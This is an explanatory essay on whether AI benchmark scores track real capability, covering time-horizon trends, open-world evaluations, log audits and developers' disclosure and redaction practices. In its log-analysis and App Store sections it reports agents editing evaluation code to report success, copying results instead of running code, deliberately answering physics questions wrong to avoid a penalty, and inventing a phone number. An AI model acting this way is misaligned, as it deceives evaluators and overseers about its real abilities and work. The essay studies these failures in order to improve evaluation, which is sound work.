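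The founder inferred that the published gains did not reflect economic usefulness or general ability. One suggested explanation was that AI companies were training on the test answers. Another was that most benchmarks resembled exams, with short puzzles that never required a model to remember what it had learned half an hour earlier. A third was that models tended to give answers that sounded clever. The models kept reporting speculative flaws even when the developers told them to report only those an attacker could exploit in a live service.

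Part of this evidence had the same weakness the founder was criticising in others. The internal benchmark had already begun to saturate, so it could not have shown much further progress. But saturation doesn't explain why developers were finding no more bugs, so that observation deserves more weight.

It still came from one product. Another developer working on the same problem saw the same pattern, but was unsure whether the problem was the reasoning models themselves or that they needed different instructions, which the team had not yet optimised. A search company's private set of questions also ranked models much as public benchmarks did, which fitted poorly with the explanation that companies were cheating. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company worked hard to keep test data out of training, but tuned its models towards prominent benchmarks and was probably overfitting to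 them somewhat.

The founder planned to judge future progress by tests like playing the video game Pokémon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that had disappointed the company, had already got much further in Pokémon than earlier Claude models.

In METR's first trial of AI assistance, which began around the same time, experienced developers took longer with AI. The founder's doubts about usefulness were therefore reasonable, but later results did not support them. Demirer and colleagues found that early users' commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The best 50% horizon on METR's tasks, which include cybersecurity, increased from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

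### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 was disappointing for a different reason. It improved on earlier models, but by less than some people had forecast. tdo reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, Grok 4. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to 25.

Commenters compared these results with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published that spring. One pointed out that its fastest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. Another noted that the scenario needed a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out.

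The 85% forecast was a poor test of progress because it was above the rough ceiling of 83.6%. An agent that failed every faulty task could not have reached 85%, however capable it was. The rise from 64% to 75% is about one step on the logistic curve if the ceiling is 83.6%, but half a step if the ceiling is 100%.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a more careful reading. Very fast progress might have brought horizons of eight hours by then, and it had not happened. Companies had scaled up training heavily without any very large jump. Yet horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress was slower than the boldest forecasts and faster than before, and both statements came from the same data.

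The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which model the comparison starts from. Measured only from o3, which had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and appeared on METR's chart 112 days before GPT-5, the doubling time is about 195 days, close to the old pace. But o3 was itself a large step beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, and two models are too few to show when a slowdown began.

The commenters who doubted the *AI 2027* curve were right about the rest of that year, since METR's December estimate for Opus 4.5 implies an 80% horizon well short of four hours. But people who thought GPT-5 marked the start of a plateau were wrong. In February 2026, just over six months after adding GPT-5 to its chart, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's. METR had changed its task set in between, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, but even its lower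 bound was more than double GPT-5's horizon.

### Merge rates in March 2026

The third claim of stagnation rested on METR's study of whether maintainers would accept agents' patches. Test scores rose across the five models in the study, but according to this claim, the share of patches good enough to merge did not.

A ceiling can't explain a flat acceptance rate here, because maintainers accepted the average model's work on about 23% of tasks, compared with 68% of the human patches. The claim is also only that the rate stopped rising, which doesn't depend on the units. In these respects it was a better argument for a stall than any based on SWE-bench Verified scores.

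With only 95 tasks, the results were noisy. At an acceptance rate of 23%, the margin of error for one model is about eight points. Two models would have to differ by roughly 12 points, or somewhat less because they attempted the same tasks, before chance became an unlikely explanation. A real gain of five points from one model to the next could easily go undetected.

The flat stretch was also short. Acceptances rose a lot from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the claim applied only to the last four models, which came out within about seven months. Even during that stretch, the rejected patches tended to have milder faults.

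The study's data end before Opus 4.5. Later evidence points to progress, including the jump in commits after that model's release and METR's pilot comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. But neither measures whether a maintainer would accept the code, so they don't directly refute the claim. Repeating the maintainer review with models from 2026 would test the claim directly.

### METR's November 2026 results

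Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth in a year. These results cover public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released.

METR needed new tasks to measure this because its old ones had become too easy. Since May 2026, it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the old task set. Saturation makes these estimates very uncertain rather than flattening them as it does a percentage score. METR can locate the 50% horizon only if the agent fails some tasks and passes others. When an agent passes nearly everything, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data move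 that point a long way.

Adding long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it reported that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 had fallen from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive. Having specialists attempt each of 50 tasks twice, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, so any change in pace between old and new task sets may be partly due to the tasks.

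The new tests also covered work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

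Training probably explains much of the difference. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is easiest in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and much harder where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. Most benchmarks also need answers that a program can check. Developers therefore train models most heavily on the work that benchmarks measure best, so benchmark trends are likely to overstate progress on other work.

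Models can score poorly on judgment and still be improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is slightly at odds with the verdict that no design was useful. Perhaps the bar is lower than usefulness, or the verdict mostly concerns weaker models. The ratings have risen either way, but the categories are too broad to show how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

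METR (2026) was similarly cautious when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and one test of speeding up the training of a small language model. That conclusion does not extend to tasks that can't be scored automatically.

### A possible real plateau

Epoch AI has also found that models learn little when they play the same game repeatedly. This is more likely to be a real plateau than a benchmark score stuck near its maximum, because a model that still makes mistakes has room to improve and can use each new game to apply what it learned from the last.

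Learning on the job matters outside games. A new employee's tenth monthly report is usually better than the first, because the employee has learned how the company works and what the manager dislikes. Most agent benchmarks start every task afresh, so agents could keep setting records on them without getting any better at this kind of learning.

But this flat line shows one model's scores over repeated games, and a stall in AI progress would have to show up across successive models. If each new generation played better from the start but still gained nothing from practice, that would be strong evidence that developers are stuck on this skill. The harness could matter too, because the same model might learn with good notes from earlier games but not without them. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar environments, leading models went from almost nothing to over 70%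 in eight months, which is a reason not to extrapolate from a poor result.

### Checks that separate a worn-out test from a stall

The easiest way to check whether progress has stalled is to audit the tasks that the best agents still fail. If the agent that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, only about 13 of its failures were on sound tasks, and further progress could barely raise the score. If it passed some of the faulty tasks, more of its failures were on sound ones, so auditors should also check a sample of passes. If most of the remaining failures proved fair, that would be evidence of a stall.

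Evaluators can also give old and new agents a harder set of similar tasks. If agents that tie on the old set get different scores on the harder one, the flat score came from the old set, not from stalled progress. Over eight months to July 2026, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified had recently taken six months to rise by six. Lenient tests and agents looking up fixes inflated the larger gain, but hardly enough to account for all of it. The harder tasks must still be easy enough for some agents to pass, because scores stuck at 1% are as uninformative as scores stuck at 98%.

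Cost and reliability can improve while the score stands still. If a new agent matches the old one's score at a fifth of the price, developers have made progress that a chart of pass rates does not show. Measuring success over repeated attempts helps to separate agents with high scores. For an agent equally likely to solve every task, a rise from 88% to 95% on single attempts lifts the chance of eight successes in a row from 36% to 66%, and a further rise to 98% lifts it to about 85%. Such gains may decide whether a firm can leave an agent unsupervised. Faulty tasks limit this measure too, so it works best after an audit of the tasks.

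Results from real-world use are the most relevant check, but they need careful interpretation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

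Naam's other ratios are larger but less informative. Naam gets one of them, 133, by dividing a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours by OpenAI's internal figure. That implies an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. But METR's measured 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and the matching 80% horizon is probably five to seven hours. Using the 80% horizon would make the ratio 25 to 35, in line with Naam's figure for matched models.

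Critics have suggested that some of the real tasks were impossible. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. A 33-fold gap would still leave a factor of about eight to explain, and the most likely reason is that the real tasks are messier.

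People also change what they ask of an agent as it improves. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. It also expected overall research progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. At those rates, a team that split its requests equally between the two kinds of work would see its agents succeed 52% of the time. If it then moved to 70% inference coding, the rate would fall to 41% with no change in the agents.

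Holding the type or length of task fixed removes much of this effect. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is a gain of about one step on the logistic curve, equivalent to a rise from 74% to 80% on a benchmark with an 83.6% ceiling.

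## Evaluation and disclosure practices that would track capability

A benchmark that runs hundreds of tasks automatically has to keep each one cheap, well-defined and easy to grade, and these constraints cause many of the errors in its scores. An open-world evaluation instead gives an agent one or a few long, real tasks in a real setting, and people study the whole run.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Scores can be too high because any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train models on, so a model that has never seen the test may still have practised on very similar tasks. Scores can be too low because a benchmark with several hundred tasks has a small budget for each one. Anthropic spent about $20,000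 having a team of agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a machine. Five hundred tasks at that price would cost $10 million. An agent can also fail a benchmark task because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In a single, closely watched run, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue.

The aim also differs. A pass rate describes average performance under fixed conditions, while Kapoor and colleagues want to find the most an agent can do with a generous budget and some help. Knowing this gives early warning, because a task that costs $1,000 and needs a helper today may soon be cheap and routine. The average is more useful to a firm deciding whether to use an agent next week.

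### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the slow, bureaucratic part, such as signing certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers.

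The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Success meant that Apple published the app. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable help from help the agent should not have needed. Two dry runs, which stopped before submission, exposed faults in the setup. The researchers told the agent it was being evaluated, reasoning that a capable model would probably guess and that publishing an app demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knows it is a test.

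The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a crash in the harness. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it lost track of login details it already had. After a team member prompted it, the agent found another way in and continued.

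The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so a grader that checked only for publication would have recorded a pass and missed these problems.

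### What one success can show

A single success is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent succeeds on all *n* attempts, the lowest success rate compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level is the *p* for which *p*^*n* = 0.05. That rate is 5% after one success in one attempt and 37% after three in three.

Published successes can overstate how reliable an agent is. If 20 teams each try a task that an agent completes 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and teams that succeed are the most likely to write about it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single run can't establish reliability or rank two agents, since one agent's results may vary more between runs than the two agents differ. They recommend reporting a success rate over many attempts, or per dollar spent, where funding allows.

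Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did. They propose allowing help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and recording when, why and how each person stepped in. This still involves judgment, and they cite their own decision to blame the crash on the harness rather than the agent.

Nobody can repeat the App Store test exactly, either. Apple may change its process, and a later agent might find a description of this run online. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs so that outsiders can at least check their analysis. They accept the loss of standardisation because standard conditions are part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. That is a reasonable argument for using open-world evaluations as early warnings, but benchmarks are still needed to measure trends.

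*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a July 2026 project in which Claude agents, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, or roughly 49,000 lines a day. One person could not have read that much code closely, so the agents must have done most of the work. A benchmark of 15-minute repairs could not have shown that agents were capable of a project this large.

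The port is much weaker evidence about software work in general. The old program gave the agents an unusually exact target, which a team designing a new product doesn't have. One project also can't show how often such ports fail, or how one would go under a supervisor who knew the code less well. A successful port also doesn't show how easy the new code will be to maintain. In Anthropic's compiler experiment, the compiler passed 99% of a standard set of tests and could compile the Linux kernel, but once it reached around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

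### Reading the logs

Evaluators can study logs from ordinary benchmarks too. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of these logs and collected the errors that other evaluators had found in their own. Some of these errors make the agent look more capable than it is. Some agents were asked to reproduce a study's results by running its code but read the results from a text file instead. Others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

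Other errors make agents look less able than they are. CAPTCHAs and pop-ups stop web agents regardless of their other abilities. Graders count a refusal to attempt a task as a failure. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. One log from OpenAI's o3 contains reasoning for deliberately getting physics questions wrong to avoid an expected penalty for doing too well.

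Kirgis and colleagues, for example, examined runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that more capable agents did relatively worse on, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. AI judges then read each log alongside the instructions and the expected answer, without seeing the grade, and decided whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked the results by hand.

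They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But a search that starts from suspicious failures is better at finding wrongly failed attempts than wrongly passed ones. The benchmark also had tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, so 40.0% may still be too high for some agents.

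Logs can also help predict how agents will behave outside the test. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would likely see more rule-breaking with GPT-4 Turbo than with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

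Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. This is their reply to the objection that a shortcut should count as success because finding it takes ability. It seems right for most purposes, since a company's own bugs have no published fix to copy.

People can't read every log, so they use AI judges, which make mistakes. These mistakes matter most when the behaviour the judge is looking for is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches 18 of these but also flags 5% of the honest runs, which is 49. Only 27% of the flagged runs involve cheating, and an evaluator who counted flags would report more than three times the true rate. People therefore have to check the flagged runs, which is feasible with 67 of them. They should also check a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how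 much cheating the judge missed.

### Private tasks and regular audits

A log may show that an agent looked up an answer, but it may not reveal that the agent had memorised one. Keeping the tasks private is the most direct protection against memorisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that handle images and text, not with agents.

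Outsiders can't find faults in private tasks. Researchers could identify patches wrongly marked as passing on SWE-bench Verified only because the tasks and the agents' patches were public. Tasks also don't stay entirely private once an evaluator sends them to a model on its developer's servers. A sensible compromise is for evaluators to publish each set of tasks when they retire it and replace it with a new private set. Outsiders can then audit the old set and use it to judge how careful the designers are.

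The people who maintain a benchmark can audit it regularly without checking every task. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks. Experts review 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures, chosen at random, and find that 5 of the passes were wrong and 15 of the failures were right. The corrected success rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

or 78%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The raw score of 80% was nearly right, but only because the two kinds of error almost cancelled. A new sample each time the record rises would show whether the balance was changing.

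Kapoor and colleagues point out that scores from before and after a benchmark repair are not comparable unless someone reruns the older models. Terminal-Bench's maintainers reran many agents after repairing tasks. Without those reruns, a 12-point increase caused by the repairs could have been mistaken for an improvement in the agents.

### Calibrating scores against results in use

Even a clean benchmark doesn't directly estimate how much of an agent's work will be accepted. To estimate that, someone has to keep comparing scores with later results. The following sketch uses invented numbers.

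A software company takes five agents with different benchmark scores. It gives each agent 100 issues drawn at random from its queue, so that no agent gets an easier share. Reviewers accept or reject the patches without knowing which agent wrote them.

| Benchmark score | Patches accepted | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 22% |
| 60% | 33% | 29% |
| 70% | 31% | 35% |
| 80% | 45% | 41% |
| 90% | 46% | 48% |

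The straight line that fits these results best is

accepted = 35 + 0.64 × (score − 70)

with both quantities in percent. Ten more points on the benchmark are therefore worth about six more accepted patches in every hundred. For a new agent that scores 85%, the line predicts that reviewers will accept about 45% of its patches.

With only five agents, the 95% prediction interval for that forecast is wide, running from 28% to 61%. On a bug that takes an hour to fix by hand, the agent would save time at 45% if checking its patch took less than 27 minutes, but at 28% the limit would be 17 minutes. Fifteen agents with the same scatter and the same range of scores would narrow the interval to about ten points either way. Few companies could run such a trial alone, but companies with similar code might share one.

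The company should also check whether the benchmark predicts acceptance better than each model's release date does.

Then the company should record its forecast for each new agent before using it, and compare that forecast with the result. One agent well below the line might be bad luck, but five in a row below it would happen by chance only about once in 32 times. That would suggest that high scores had become easier to earn without a matching gain in useful work, perhaps through contamination or training aimed at the benchmark. Old calibrations can fail this way, as happened to the Center for AI Safety's AI judge of freelance work when newer models arrived.

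### A minimum report for a score

Readers can use a score in this way only if they know what produced it. The table lists the minimum that a developer or evaluator should publish with a score, using the example of an invented agent that scored 71% on a 500-task benchmark.

| Item | Example of an adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model identifier and the dates of the runs |
| Harness | Name, version, tools, internet access and any changes to the default instructions |
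| Effort and cost | Highest effort setting, two-hour limit, average of $1.40 per attempt |
| Attempts | Three per task; the score is the average, not the best of three |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 67% to 75% |
| Task version | Version 2.1, all 500 tasks |
| Contamination checks | Tasks were public before training ended; reviewers searched the logs for looked-up answers |
| Known faults | An audit found 20 tasks that a correct solution can fail |
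| Human help | Staff restarted four runs after a server crash |

The evaluator already has most of this information. Leaving out one line can be very misleading. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores from different setups, and a reader who saw only one could not guess the other.

NIST AI 800-3 separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. An agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks will score exactly 80% on each of ten runs, so its accuracy on those tasks is certain. But a different 100 tasks of the same kind could easily have given 72% or 88%. If an agent instead had an 80% chance of solving every task, a thousand attempts would put both kinds of accuracy within about 2.5 points. Extra runs therefore cannot replace extra tasks, and a report should state which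 kind of accuracy its uncertainty interval describes.

NIST estimates the two with a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty. It tried the method on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. Agent benchmarks usually have fewer tasks and fewer runs, so their uncertainty intervals would tend to be wider.

### What system cards and official guidance ask for

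Developers publish most of their own evidence in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Some include a summary by an outside evaluator. METR (2026) reported that it based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and a few tests it ran during ten working days of access. This disclosure is useful because it lets readers see that METR relied mainly on information from the developer.

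METR drafted that summary and the one for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The model version also matters. In the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR dated its observations 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and they concern a snapshot of the model that its later assessment calls "Model 3 Early".

Evidence from staff surveys has been harder to interpret. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked for basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) raised similar problems in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, including the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Survey results need the equivalent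 of the minimum report as much as benchmark scores do.

Kirgis and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should release the logs behind their scores by default, with restricted access where necessary. They say that developers currently ask the public to trust benchmark results without evidence when they release models.

Official guidance covers ordinary language-model tests better than it covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how unreliable agents can be from one run to the next, which a single pass rate does not capture.

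In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own best-practice document. The network excluded agent evaluations from the document's scope, although it noted that many of the practices apply to them, and referred readers to NIST's draft, a protocol by METR and the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. It also excluded guidance on interpreting results. The document therefore gives buyers of agents the least help with how to evaluate agents and what the results mean, the two things they most need to know.

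### Models that the public can't test

Better reports on released models would still leave out the most capable ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. Whether or not they are right, the best public score is only a lower limit on what existing models can do.

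Leaving out internal models also affects estimates of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

That higher estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 1.9 refers to growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'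 models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The public can assess those index figures, but METR relied mainly on other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. It said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

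Such terms are valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are. But readers still can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's own report. An evaluator with deeper access will learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so the most informative assessments are likely to be the most heavily redacted.

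### A speed-up of "not yet" two

Differences between the public and private versions of a document can matter even when the public version is accurate. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but had "not yet" doubled its pace. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, but considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

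The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers of the public version could have assumed a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, which a published estimate with a range would have prevented. The distinction also affected a safety decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

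In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that protecting information from competitors is no reason to withhold it from a committee that would not publish it.

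### How much developers should disclose

The case for openness is strongest where experts have not yet agreed on how to measure something. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues this about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, other companies can copy methods that work, scientists without a stake in AI companies can reach their own conclusions, and everyone can tell whether an evaluator is careful or just friendly to the company. The same reasoning applies to capability scores, because a company that can choose its evaluator and keep the evidence private could get a favourable verdict that nobody can check.

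Cotra accepts that openness has limits. For example, METR published a description of the methods it used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but not the prompts or code. Companies have good reason to hide how they train their models, and details that speed up a rival could also make AI development harder to control. But this argument barely applies to the minimum report, because the number of attempts, the task version and the margin of error reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model.

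Scores for unreleased models are a harder case, because rivals may learn from them what is achievable. Publishing them after a delay would reduce that problem but make them much less useful. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, a horizon published six months late would be about a third of the current one. Immediate, confidential disclosure to a regulator or a parliamentary committee would avoid the delay but would not help buyers or independent researchers.

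Security sometimes justifies a short delay before publishing a result. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about theirs four weeks before they published it, because the method could help spammers. Setting up the agent had taken about eight hours of staff time and $50, and a spammer would have to do this only once to submit any number of apps.

Contamination is the best argument against publishing complete logs, since a log may contain the answer to a task that evaluators still want to use. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Evaluators could also publish the full logs once they retire the tasks. Until then, they could report, without revealing answers, how many runs they examined, how many contained shortcuts or outside obstacles, and how much the score changed after they corrected for them.
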